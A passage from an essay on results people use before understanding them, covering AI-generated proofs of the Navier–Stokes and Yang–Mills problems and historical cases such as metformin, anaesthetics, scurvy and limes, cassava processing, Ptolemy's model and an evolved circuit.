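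The ripples also have to die away in time. Shear from the vortex first makes each ripple grow, and then viscosity damps it. But such a ripple can carry momentum only in a limited range of directions, so the first part of the proof has to shape the vortex so that the momentum it lacks always lies within that range. Adding the ripples creates smaller errors, and further rounds of corrections reduce these until only a smooth force remains.

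Part II alone runs to more than a hundred pages, most of which show that the errors shrink. But Lei and Ren can explain what each stage is for, an explanation Gómez-Serrano had found missing from the original. They also simplified the proof. OpenAI's version first matches only the main part of the missing momentum, whereas theirs matches all of it at once. Theirs also recalculates part of the pressure once in each round, instead of several times. They also relate the ripples to a family of methods that Camillo De Lellis, László Székelyhidi and others had already developed, in which rapid oscillations produce a chosen average effect.

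If people can explain a proof, simplify it and say which older ideas it resembles, they understand it by any of the usual accounts, including Avigad's. Lei and Ren reached that point in less than three months, whereas the human scientists in Chiang's story were ten years behind the metahuman papers they deciphered. Gamburd may still be right that AI systems will write proofs no one can read, but people could follow this one once they studied it.

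It is less clear whether the proof will change the study of fluids. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations could give researchers new tools for problems such as turbulence. The proof also does not settle whether a fluid can break down with no outside force.

### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI handled its next result of this kind quite differently. On 26 October it announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe every fundamental force except gravity. Mathematicians want to know whether the theory's predictions, which nobody doubts, describe a consistent mathematical object. Proving that they do is one part of another of Clay's $1 million problems. The other part is proving that the theory has a *mass gap*, meaning roughly that it predicts no massless particles, and OpenAI's proof doesn't cover that.

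Peter Woit of Columbia University, a severe critic of the announcement, quotes it in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). OpenAI had the written proof on 9 September, the day after it published the Navier–Stokes one, but waited for the Lean version, which was finished on 16 October. Even then it did not publish the proof. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI left the release to a group of five outside physicists under David Gross. They kept the 1,147 pages private because they first wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct. The mathematicians who advise OpenAI on publishing results called for the proof to be released immediately.

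On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and released the Lean files, about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that the physicists had checked that the theorem in the files matches the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. Later that month, after more criticism, they released the 1,147 pages too. Woit records this in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* and describes their assessments of the accompanying material, on theories closer to real particle physics, as highly incomplete.

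The committee had therefore accepted a proof that its members could not fully follow, relying on a machine's check and their own reading of the theorem. This was reasonable if they read the theorem correctly, but Woit thinks they did not. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he quotes a passage from Clay's official description that excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless one also establishes further properties of the theory.

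The passage concerns a common way of constructing such theories, which is to define the theory on a grid of points and make the grid finer and finer. A compactness argument shows that the predictions converge for some sequence of these grids, but it doesn't identify the theory they converge to. Similarly, any infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1 contains a sequence that converges, but knowing this isn't enough to find the limit. One of Woit's readers worried that a construction might just be a complicated way to reach a theory in which particles never interact.

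Woit says that OpenAI has proved only existence of this weak kind. The committee judged that the proof meets the existence part of the problem, and one of its members, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the official description with Edward Witten. Jaffe presumably knows what the passage was meant to exclude, but Woit quotes it accurately, and other experts can't tell from Jaffe's membership why the exclusion doesn't apply. They can settle the matter by reading the theorem closely, without following the proof.

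The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, so if it is hard to follow, unfamiliar concepts do not seem to be the reason. Witten told Mint that he saw nothing that had to stop Balaban's programme, only great complication, and that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". On that view, the model supplied labour that more mathematicians like Balaban could have provided. Witten expects the mass gap to be harder because there is no earlier work of this kind to build on, so a machine's proof of it might be more likely to contain unfamiliar ideas.

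People also now have help working through such proofs. Woit notes that within hours of the Lean files' release, other groups had AI agents deriving written explanations from them. These explanations could have the fault Hansen's team found and describe a different proof from the one Lean checked. But they suggest that a formal proof can be a starting point for an explanation as well as a substitute for one.

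### What a proof is for

Maynard told NPR that the point of the Navier–Stokes problem had always been to gain the understanding behind the answer, not only the answer itself. William Thurston gave the classic defence of this view in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is just part of this. In his opinion, the unease about the four-colour proof came from "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof" and had little to do with doubts that it was correct.

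Early in his career, Thurston proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. Others found it hard to learn what he knew from his papers, and within a few years people were leaving the field because they had heard that he was solving all its open problems. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into helping others think as he did, and that subject flourished. An AI system that published proofs faster than anyone could absorb them might drive people out of a field in the same way, even if every proof was understandable.

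The mathematician David Bessis uses the phrase "theorem economy" for a profession that rewards people for proving theorems, although he sees its real product as human understanding. This worked fairly well while people could hardly prove a difficult theorem without coming to understand something new. Once a machine can supply the theorem without the understanding, the profession rewards the wrong thing. Terence Tao, another mathematician, talks of *digesting* a proof, which means working out which of its ideas matter and how they fit with the rest of the subject. That work remains after someone has found and checked the proof.

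In a partial concession to this, OpenAI won't seek academic credit for its models' latest discoveries, Engadget reports, and credit for explanations will go to the people who write them. That may encourage people to work through the results, but there are many. By Engadget's count, OpenAI's earlier October release contained solutions or progress on 372 major problems. At two months each, they would take Lei and Ren 62 years.

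The reply to Thurston is that knowing a statement is true is worthwhile even if one never learns why. Another of OpenAI's October results is an announced disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is roughly the claim that no method can solve certain problems quickly. Hundreds of papers assume the hypothesis, in fields as different as databases and computational biology. If the disproof is correct, conclusions that rest on the hypothesis lose their support, and people who had given up looking for faster methods have a reason to start again, even if they never read the disproof.

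Knowing that a theorem is true also helps people decide where to look for understanding. Even Woit, who calls the Yang–Mills manuscript "slop", grants that if Lean has verified a proof of something new and important, there is something worthwhile in it, and digging for it may be worth the trouble. Mathematicians struggled through 166 bad pages on Navier–Stokes because they already believed the theorem.

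How useful a result is when nobody can understand its proof depends on the theorem. Knowing that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false would be very useful, even if nobody could ever understand a disproof. The Boolean Pythagorean triples result would be of very little use, because almost nobody needs to know that the integers from 1 to 7,825 cannot be split into two sets, neither of which contains a Pythagorean triple.

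### What stood in the way

The four questions for placing an example give different answers in each case.

| Proof | Who used it? | How did they check it? | Who understands it now? | What stood in the way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours | Mathematicians who study maps and networks | Several programs, then Coq | Specialists, though nobody has one short reason for the theorem | Number of cases |
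| Pythagorean triples | Hardly anyone | A verified checking program | Specialists understand the method, nobody knows a reason for 7,825 | Size, and perhaps the lack of any reason |
| Navier–Stokes | Mathematicians who study fluids | Lean | Lei and Ren, and probably other specialists | Length and poor writing |
| Yang–Mills | No clear use so far | Lean, and a committee that read the theorem | The committee did not claim to, in full | Length, and methods that few people know |

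People do not yet fully understand these proofs, but none is known to be beyond human understanding, and people already understand a good part of three of them. The Yang–Mills proof is the least understood, but its full text had been public for only days or weeks when Woit dismissed it, and mathematicians had been working with Balaban's methods for decades.

The Pythagorean triples result comes closest to a permanent limit on what people can understand. But it would be an example only if the reason the threshold is 7,825 were itself too long for anyone to learn, and nobody has evidence of that.

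These cases are also a poor sample of what AI systems might eventually do. People posed all the problems. OpenAI's agents could read human mathematics while they worked, and they built on human methods, so it isn't surprising that people could recognise the ideas. A system that spent years on its own questions, using concepts it had developed itself, might write proofs whose ideas people wouldn't recognise.

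## Medicines and crafts that worked before anyone knew why

A proof assistant can check a theorem, but doctors have to try a drug on people. For most of history, they judged remedies by experience, often with a mistaken idea of how the remedies worked. Farmers and toolmakers learned their methods in much the same way. Some of these methods have been used for centuries, so they are a better guide than recent proofs to what happens when people depend on something they can't explain.

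### Metformin

Medieval herbalists used goat's rue to treat symptoms of what we now call diabetes. The plant contains guanidine, and in 1917 researchers found that guanidine could lower blood sugar in rabbits. Two Irish chemists made a related compound, metformin, in 1922, but it went unused for a long time, according to *The Current and Potential Therapeutic Use of Metformin*. Doctors first tried galegine, another substance from the plant, which proved too toxic, according to Rena, Hardie and Pearson (2017) in *The mechanisms of action of metformin*. In the 1940s doctors gave metformin to people with malaria and noticed that it sometimes lowered their blood sugar. They saw this as a drawback at first, according to *Mass Spectrometry Study about In Vitro and In Vivo Reaction*. European doctors began prescribing it for diabetes in the late 1950s, and American doctors in the 1990s.

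By the 1950s chemists knew metformin's structure, and doctors knew it treated diabetes and could measure its effect on blood sugar. Nobody knew what it did inside a cell. Blood sugar was also only a stand-in for patients' health, because a drug can improve it and still shorten a patient's life. In 1998, after doctors had been prescribing metformin for forty years, a large British trial reported 36 per cent fewer deaths among overweight patients assigned to it than among those treated mainly by diet.

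They had also prescribed phenformin, a stronger related drug, until most countries withdrew it in the late 1970s because it sometimes caused a dangerous build-up of lactic acid. *Metformin*, a 2024 review, puts the rate of this complication with metformin at roughly 3 to 9 cases per 100,000 patients a year. Even at ten times that rate, a year-long trial with 1,000 patients would produce less than one case on average, so doctors learned of phenformin's danger from the patients it harmed.

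Biochemists can now explain much of the danger. Both drugs slow the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, and phenformin slows them more. The liver normally uses a lot of energy to turn lactic acid into sugar. When it has less energy for this, the blood contains less sugar but more acid. The kidneys remove metformin from the body, so doctors lower the dose or stop the drug if a patient's kidneys fail. They can foresee that danger without a complete account of how the drug works.

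Researchers still disagree about which of metformin's effects matter most at ordinary doses. Many experiments on cells used far higher concentrations than patients have in their blood. The drug also acts in the gut, and a version that mostly stays there still lowers blood sugar. *Can Metformin Exert as an Active Drug on Endothelial Dysfunction* calls the mechanism "not fully understood and even controversial", and suggests that such uncertainty is common for drugs with herbal origins, since nobody designed them to act on a particular target. Biochemists can understand each of the competing explanations, but they don't have enough data about a drug that does several things at once to settle the question.

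### Anaesthetics

Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since 1846, when William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston. *Windows to Consciousness* cites a figure of over 300 million patients a year. The first users could check the main effect immediately, because patients who would otherwise have screamed lay still and later remembered nothing.

Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton independently noticed that the more easily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs. This suggested that anaesthetics work by dissolving in the fatty membranes of nerve cells. The rule made good predictions for many drugs, but the explanation didn't fit some anaesthetics that come in two mirror-image forms. Both forms dissolve equally well in oil, yet one is much more potent. This difference makes sense if the drug has to fit into a protein, as a right hand fits only a right glove.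 Researchers later altered a single building block of one such protein in mice, and the mice became much less sensitive to two common anaesthetics.

Anaesthetics act on many proteins, but *Preoptic Area Modulation of Arousal in Natural and Drug Induced Unconscious States* describes their common effect as strengthening the signals that quieten nerve cells, weakening those that excite them, or both. Researchers are trying to find out which brain circuits matter most. A minority think there is a single main target. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, for example, favours microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, as part of a speculative quantum theory of consciousness.

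Anaesthesia may be the best medical candidate for a useful result that humans can never fully understand. *A pressure-reversible cellular mechanism of general anesthetics* attributes the gap in understanding mainly to the lack of a physiological account of consciousness. If McGinn is right that humans cannot grasp the theory that explains consciousness, then we will never fully know why anaesthetics remove it, even though hundreds of millions of people benefit from them every year.

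But that part would be smaller than it first seems. Suppose researchers learned exactly which brain activity a person needs to be conscious and how each drug stops it. They could then design better anaesthetics and predict which patients would need more, even if nobody could say why that activity comes with experience. They would understand the drugs in most of the ways that matter to an anaesthetist. McGinn's claim about consciousness is also in dispute, so anaesthesia can't provide independent support for it.

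The missing theory makes it harder to check whether an anaesthetic has worked. Many patients also receive a drug that paralyses their muscles, so someone who is awake may be unable to move. They may also forget the experience afterwards. Researchers have tested for awareness by using a tight cuff to keep the paralysing drug out of one arm, then asking the patient to squeeze a hand. A small share of patients do, but it is unclear how much they are experiencing. A full theory of consciousness would help to settle that.

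### How the British navy lost a cure

Scurvy rots the gums, reopens old wounds and eventually kills. It comes from a lack of vitamin C, which the body needs to make collagen, the protein that holds tissues together. Sailors who lived on salt meat and biscuit usually fell ill after two or three months. By about 1600, some captains and surgeons knew that lemons helped, but they also believed a great deal that was false. John Woodall, a surgeon who recommended lemon juice in 1617, believed that a cure should begin with "the opening of obstructions". *Ancient Methods of Treatment* (1906) reprints his instructions, which start with an enema, followed by bleeding.

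In 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, gave twelve sick sailors six different treatments, two men to each. *Scurvy*, a history of the disease, describes this as an attempt to study sailors' diet experimentally. The two who got oranges and lemons recovered fastest, and one was fit for duty within six days. But Lind thought scurvy came from damp air blocking perspiration, and he recommended preserving the juice by heating it for hours, which destroys much of the vitamin C. The navy began issuing lemon juice generally only in 1795, after which scurvy largely disappeared from its ships.

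Nobody knew what in the juice cured scurvy, but the acid was an obvious guess. In 1800 the naval physician Thomas Trotter claimed in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* that he had cured scurvy with crystals of pure citric acid, and that they worked as well as fresh fruit. The crystals contain no vitamin C, but his patients may have been eating fresh food in port, which would have cured them.

If acid cured scurvy, any sour fruit should work. Gillespie's *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer* had already recommended the preserved juice of "limes or lemons" as if they were interchangeable. Pennon's *Some Observations on the Pathology and Prevailing Diseases of Hot Climates* reports that when his ship ran short of lime juice, the best substitute anyone could think of was tamarinds, which are very sour but contain little vitamin C. Around 1860, the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian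 limes, which grew in British colonies. Limes are at least as sour as lemons, so there seemed to be no medical reason to object.

In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London found that fresh lime juice was only about a quarter as effective as fresh lemon juice, and that preserved lime juice was almost useless. The original ration had left little room for such a loss, because an ounce of fresh lemon juice contains about 11 milligrams of vitamin C and around 10 a day is enough to prevent scurvy. At a quarter of the strength, an ounce of fresh lime juice would provide less than 3 milligrams.

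Few people noticed the change at the time because steamships had shortened most voyages. Sailors reached port and ate fresh food before scurvy could develop, so the navy's excellent record no longer showed whether the juice worked. The Arctic expedition of 1875 did test it, because its two ships, *Alert* and *Discovery*, spent months away from fresh food. Both crews suffered badly from scurvy. An official inquiry blamed the commander for sending out sledge parties without lime juice, so the juice kept its reputation for a while longer.

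By 1900 some doctors had begun to doubt that any juice prevented scurvy. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), an unsigned medical article, asks whether the daily dose was "a mere fetich". It cites the ships *Alert* and *Discovery*, whose entire crews were said to have taken juice every day. It also cites the explorers Fridtjof Nansen and Hjalmar Johansen, who ate only walrus and bear in the Arctic and did not get scurvy. Samoyed people, it adds, were healthy on fresh reindeer meat but fell ill on salted fish. Frederick Jackson and Vaughan Harley concluded that scurvy was poisoning by tainted food.

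Jackson and Harley also experimented on monkeys. Those given meat from newly opened tins stayed well, while those given meat from tins left open for days fell ill. A third group, given the stale meat and an apple or banana every day, got a milder form of the disease. The article presents all this as strong support for the idea of poisoning, though not as proof, since there were only a few dozen experiments. With hindsight, the third group is the most interesting, because fruit should have made no difference to monkeys eating the same poison.

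These doctors were right about fresh meat, which contains a little vitamin C, and right that the navy's lime juice often failed. All they lacked was the idea that lemons and limes might differ in something other than acid. Earlier doctors had done no better. In 1847, Anderson's *On the Recent Differences of Opinion as to the Cause of Scurvy* argued with a colleague who credited milk and its casein. *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy* (1859) attributed one polar crew's long escape from the disease to measures such as dry decks, warm clothes and cheerfulness.

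In 1907 two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, gave guinea pigs scurvy by accident. Guinea pigs, like people, can't make their own vitamin C, so doctors could now use them to compare foods. Chick's team found out what was wrong with limes more than a decade before chemists identified the vitamin in the early 1930s. The team needed a good comparison and a reason to make it, but not a complete explanation.

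This is the strongest historical evidence that using a result without understanding it is fragile. People switched from lemons to limes because the difference didn't seem to matter, then trusted a safety record that was no longer evidence that the remedy worked. When limes failed, some rejected the original cure too. A better theory would have prevented this, but so would testing limes against lemons on long voyages before changing the supplier.

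### Bitter cassava

Cassava is a root crop that feeds hundreds of millions of people. According to The Conversation, the plant stores a compound called linamarin separately from an enzyme that breaks it down. Chewing or crushing the plant mixes the two and releases cyanide, and bitter varieties can contain enough to kill. The Tukanoan people of the north-west Amazon eat mainly these varieties, even though Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why “Bitter” Cassava?*, note that less poisonous ones are available.

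Tukanoan women scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate starch and fibre from the liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the starch and fibre to stand for a couple of days before baking them into bread. Chemists can explain each step. Grating brings the enzyme into contact with the linamarin, and washing carries poison away. Hydrogen cyanide boils at 26 °C, so heat drives it off. Standing gives the enzyme and microbes time to break down most of what remains.

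The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made the Tukanoan method of processing bitter cassava the best-known example of a technique whose users don't fully understand why it works. Mercier and Morin summarise his argument in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*. Tukanoan women spend about a quarter of their day on the processing. The early steps remove the bitterness and the danger of immediate poisoning, so their purpose is obvious. But small amounts of cyanide can cause goitre and nerve damage years later, and hardly anyone would connect these with the cassava bread. Someone who dropped the later steps would save time and notice nothing wrong until it was too late. Henrich concludes that people must have followed the tradition on trust, and that natural selection favoured those who did.

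Hugo Mercier and Olivier Morin doubt that the waiting takes so much faith. They asked Darna Dufour, whose measurements Henrich relies on, whether it affected the taste. She said it gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a better texture, and that people often remarked on how well a woman's bread turned out. Waiting also takes time but little effort. Mercier and Morin admit that the Tukanoans may have come to like the taste because they were used to it, and suggest letting people from other cultures try both breads.

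Taste probably does help to keep the practice going. If so, the women are checking the bread for sourness and also getting rid of cyanide, because the same fermentation does both. The navy had similarly relied on the sourness of lemons. If someone found a way to sour the dough in an hour, the bread might taste right but still contain enough cyanide to do harm.

People who know the procedure may also skip it when they are poor and hungry. A reader's comment on the article quotes the doctor Hans Rosling on an outbreak of paralysis he investigated in Africa in 1981. Everyone there knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but after a terrible harvest, poor farmers sold their processed cassava and came home so hungry that they ate raw roots. None of them had heard of anyone being poisoned. Mercier replied that this seemed to be acute poisoning, which people can more easily trace to its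 cause. Epidemics have also occurred where farmers adopted cassava without a long tradition of preparing it, which fits Henrich's view that the knowledge lies in the procedure.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Nobody recorded how the Amazonians developed their procedure, so researchers have tried to reproduce the process in a laboratory. In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment in which French students tried to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The students could move a weight on each of the wheel's four spokes to any of twelve positions. Weights close to the axle make a wheel easier to spin, and an uneven arrangement can give it a better start. The fastest wheels combine both effects.

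The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts, then passed on the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person. First-generation students ended with wheels that took about 29 seconds on average. By the fifth generation the average was about 25 seconds, and the best possible time was a little over 23. The students' understanding did not improve along with the wheels. After their attempts, they looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first generation got 4.6 right on average and the fifth got 4.5.

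In another 14 chains, each student could also pass on a written theory. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory got one that covered both effects. Students who inherited a theory about one effect understood that effect better than students with no theory, but the other worse, apparently because they no longer tried arrangements that would have revealed it. A partial explanation can thus narrow what people look at, as the acid theory of scurvy did.

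Critics focused on the test, which offered "no difference" as a third answer even though it was never correct. François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon suspected that students would assume each answer was right about a third of the time, and so lose marks for a reason unrelated to their understanding of wheels. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes how they rebuilt the apparatus, wrote two tests of 24 questions without that option, and found that understanding did rise along the chains.

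Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg, described in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. The wheels again got faster. Scores on the original ten pairs, now without the third option, rose only slightly and were not clearly related to speed. But the written theories improved over the first four generations, and people who built faster wheels tended to write better theories. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test with the ten pairs was flawed because it asked people to compare wheels when they had practised building them. The criticism is fair, although speed and theory quality might be correlated partly because both improve along a chain.

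Part of the disagreement is about words. Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, complains that Osiurak's side doesn't clearly distinguish technical reasoning from other reasoning, and that the other side says too little about what goes on in people's minds when they copy. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Morin said the students had some understanding, though imperfect, because they did not move the weights at random. Derex's team had noticed this too, and agreed that sensible guesses had sped up the improvement.

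Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, argue that a technique can improve over generations without accurate causal understanding, provided people selectively copy what succeeds. But Derex (2022), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, distinguishes improving a design from introducing a new natural effect. The wheel has a best arrangement, and once someone finds it, it can't be improved further. Early bicycles had pedals fixed to the front wheel, so makers built larger and larger wheels to go faster, until the machines became dangerous. Further progress needed a chain drive, which no adjustment of wheel size would have produced. Derex allows that people sometimes find a new effect by chance, but using one on purpose usually takes more time and effort.

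Selective copying also needs quick, accurate feedback. The students saw their wheel's speed after each attempt. Woodall had no such feedback for bleeding, because some patients recovered and nobody knew which of them would have recovered anyway. Useless and harmful practices also survive in traditions, so a long history is only weak evidence that something works.

People who make real tools for a living seem to fall between the two camps. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood's study of the Hadza of Tanzania, who hunt with bows. The researchers asked skilled bow-makers about the trade-offs in bow design and compared their answers with engineering results. According to GPS Daily's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology*, hunters became better bow-makers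 with age but knew no more about causes, and the researchers found no evidence that those who knew more made better bows. In Boyd's summary, complex technologies can evolve with "only partial causal understanding".

### Ptolemy's planets

Around 150 CE, Claudius Ptolemy published a method for predicting where the planets would appear. Astronomers used versions of it for some 1,400 years, both to cast horoscopes and to study the sky, and they could check its predictions on any clear night. The predictions were often right to within about a degree, though those for Mars could be off by several. In Ptolemy's model, the Earth stood still in the middle, and each planet moved round a small circle whose centre moved round a large circle about the Earth.

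The picture is false, but it is easy to show why it worked. Let **M** be the arrow from the Sun to Mars and **E** the arrow from the Sun to the Earth. An observer on Earth sees Mars in the direction of

**M** − **E** = **M** + (−**E**).

Ptolemy's large circle supplies **M**, and his small circle supplies −**E**, so he had unknowingly put the Earth's motion into the small circle. Predicting where Mars will appear requires only its direction, so he needed only the ratio of the two circles' radii. He gave the small circle a radius of 39.5 units and the large one a radius of 60, a ratio of 0.658. The modern ratio of the Earth's distance from the Sun to Mars's distance from the Sun is 0.656.

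Ptolemy's method itself contained a clue. For Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, the arrow from the centre of the small circle to the planet always pointed the same way as the line from the Earth to the Sun. Ptolemy had no explanation for this, but Copernicus did, because in his account the Earth's motion produces the pattern in all three planets.

The method was reliable only for the question Ptolemy designed it to answer. His theory of the Moon predicted its position well, but it did so by bringing the Moon almost twice as close to us at some times as at others. If that were true, the Moon would sometimes look nearly twice as wide, which it never does. Astronomers could ignore this if they only wanted to know where the Moon was in the sky, but they couldn't use the theory to work out its distance.

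Better measurements eventually exposed the remaining errors. Around 1600 Johannes Kepler tried to fit circles to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, using a version of Ptolemy's device for making a planet speed up and slow down. His best attempt was wrong by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's width. Earlier astronomers could not have detected so small an error, but Kepler trusted Brahe's figures and gave up circles for an ellipse. Newton later explained the ellipse by gravity. Ptolemy's contemporaries had lacked both the data and the concepts for this explanation, since they had no idea of inertia or of a force that acts between all bodies.

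### How long the gaps lasted

| Result | In wide use since | Explained | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassava processing | Ancient times | 19th and 20th centuries | Chemistry, and evidence about slow poisoning |
| Ptolemy's method | 2nd century | 17th century | Exact observations, and ideas such as inertia |
| Citrus for scurvy | 1795, in the British navy | Early 20th century | A way to compare foods, and the idea of a vitamin |
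| Anaesthetics | 1846 | In part | Data about brain circuits, and a theory of consciousness |
| Metformin | Late 1950s | In large part | Data at the doses patients take |

These cases leave little doubt about premise 1, that people can use results they don't understand. They also support premise 2, that people can check such results, but with more qualifications. Anaesthetists and astronomers could quickly and directly check the main thing they wanted. The navy had a good check until its voyages became shorter, and the Tukanoans could taste bitterness but not the last traces of cyanide.

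These cases don't show that any result is permanently beyond human understanding. A gap of fifteen centuries, like the one in astronomy, might have looked permanent to anyone alive at the time. But people eventually acquired the missing idea of inertia, and the idea behind vitamins was available even to those who rejected it. *The Lime-Juice Ration* mentions the possibility that scurvy comes from the lack of some substance in fresh vegetables, then argues against it. Only anaesthesia still depends on a question that a serious philosopher believes humans can never answer, though most of what doctors want to know about it is separate from that question.

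## Machine-made designs and superhuman play

The students in the wheel experiments improved a design they only partly understood by copying whatever had rolled fastest. A computer can do the same with far more designs, and nobody needs to know why the good ones work. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used this method to produce a circuit so strange that he then had to study how it worked.

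### A circuit with no designer

The circuit had to tell apart two tones, square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz, by keeping its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 for the other. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, says that many people thought this would be impossible with the parts he allowed. He used 100 cells in one corner of a reprogrammable chip. Each cell performs a simple logical operation and passes the result to its neighbours within a few billionths of a second. A single cycle of the tones lasted about a hundred thousand times longer, and the circuit had no clock to time it with.

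A string of 1,800 bits fixed what every cell did and which neighbours it listened to. The computer started with fifty random strings and repeated the same routine for 5,000 generations:

1. It loaded each string onto the real chip and played ten half-second bursts of the two tones in random order.
2. It scored the circuit by how much its average output differed between the tones.
3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation.
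4. It made the other 49 from parents chosen to favour high scores, often joining parts of two strings and changing 2.7 bits on average.

At five seconds per circuit, this took two to three weeks. The scoring rule mattered a great deal. Thompson's earlier attempts, which counted only whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed. The new rule rewarded very small improvements.

The best of the first fifty circuits gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. Later ones produced waveforms that would look absurd to a digital engineer, and from about generation 4,100 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. Logic cells are small amplifiers that engineers use as switches, either fully on or fully off, but the scoring did not require the circuit to use them that way.

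To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed cells at constant values and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells had to stay free. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. The damage was usually slight, such as an occasional stray pulse, but fixing one of them ruined the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

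Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range it had been exposed to during the experiment, roughly 26 to 36 °C at the chip's surface. He then heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. At both temperatures, the output flickered for one of the tones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such stories, exaggerates a little when it says that the circuit worked only at the temperature of the laboratory.

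The best circuit also scored about 7 per cent lower when it was moved to a different part of the same chip. Another member of the final population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The best circuit did worse on a second chip of the same model, too.

These failures didn't surprise Thompson. He knew that the circuit could keep time only through the physical behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature and between pieces of silicon, so he could explain why it was fragile before he knew how it worked. A user who knew only that it had passed its tests might have installed it in a cold room without realising that the cold could make it fail.

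### What Thompson and Layzell found inside

By 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell had worked out most of the mechanism. They began by treating the cells as if they were ordinary logic gates and drawing the resulting diagram, which had three parts. Whenever the input goes high, the feedback loops in the first two parts shut down within 20 nanoseconds, and the third part holds its last value. The input stays high for 50 microseconds with one tone and 500 with the other, and for nearly all of that time the circuit does nothing. But within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse, the output correctly shows whether the pulse was long or short.

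They found this hard to believe, so they measured the chip's power consumption, which fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also brought internal signals out to observe them, and built a detector on the chip for pulses too brief to see. Neither test showed any activity. A computer simulation of the circuit failed to tell the tones apart, and so did a copy made from separate components.

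Thompson and Layzell got a clue from an ancestor of the circuit, the first in the experiment to respond to frequency at all. After each pulse, it oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on how long the pulse had lasted. Something similar happens in the first part of the final circuit, and the other two parts turn the difference into a steady output. The cells that seemed unconnected lie along the paths of the most delicate signals and slightly alter their timing. Thompson and Layzell could not say how the first part keeps a trace of the pulse's length while it is inactive. They guessed that some unknown part of the chip slowly gains or loses charge.

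This incomplete explanation was already useful because it gave engineers a reason to expect the circuit to keep working. The input resets the loops in every cycle, so a fault is very unlikely to build up over a long time. A test lasting a few seconds could never rule out that such an odd circuit would run well for a month and then suddenly fail.

No one has reported finding where the original circuit stored its charge, and the manufacturer stopped making the chip soon after the experiment. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated the experiment on a modern chip, with a set-up that could load over 130 times as many circuits a second as earlier ones, and produced another working tone detector. But a new circuit on different silicon can't answer that question about the original. Thompson had planned to cure the fragility by testing every candidate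 on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages. *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) took up that problem.

Nobody outside research used the tone circuit. It is a poor example of a result that people can never understand, though popular accounts often present it as one. People checked it with an oscilloscope and now understand most of it, and understanding the rest would take a measurement that nobody has made.

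Thompson does give a general reason to expect more designs like it. People divide complicated designs into parts, restrict how the parts affect one another, and treat each part as a unit in something larger, because they couldn't keep track otherwise. An automatic search that only measures the final behaviour doesn't need these divisions, so its designs may have no parts with separate jobs.

### Radio chips in minutes

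The chips that send and receive high-frequency radio signals contain small metal structures that guide, split and combine the waves. Engineers normally choose a familiar shape for each structure and adjust its dimensions. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that starting from a familiar shape excludes most possible designs. Its method starts from the behaviour an engineer wants and finds a shape that produces it, and that shape can be almost anything.

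Karahan, Shao and Sengupta, in *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, apply the same idea to antennas, dividing a surface into small pieces and letting a computer search for a good arrangement. If the surface were a grid of 16 by 16 squares, each with or without metal, there would be 2^256 arrangements, or about 10^77. Calculating the electromagnetic field for even a small share of them would take far too long. A neural network trained to predict the result can evaluate a shape much faster. *Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits* notes that accurate predictors are hard to train when shapes can vary so freely, which is a good reason to simulate or measure the chosen shape properly before relying on it.

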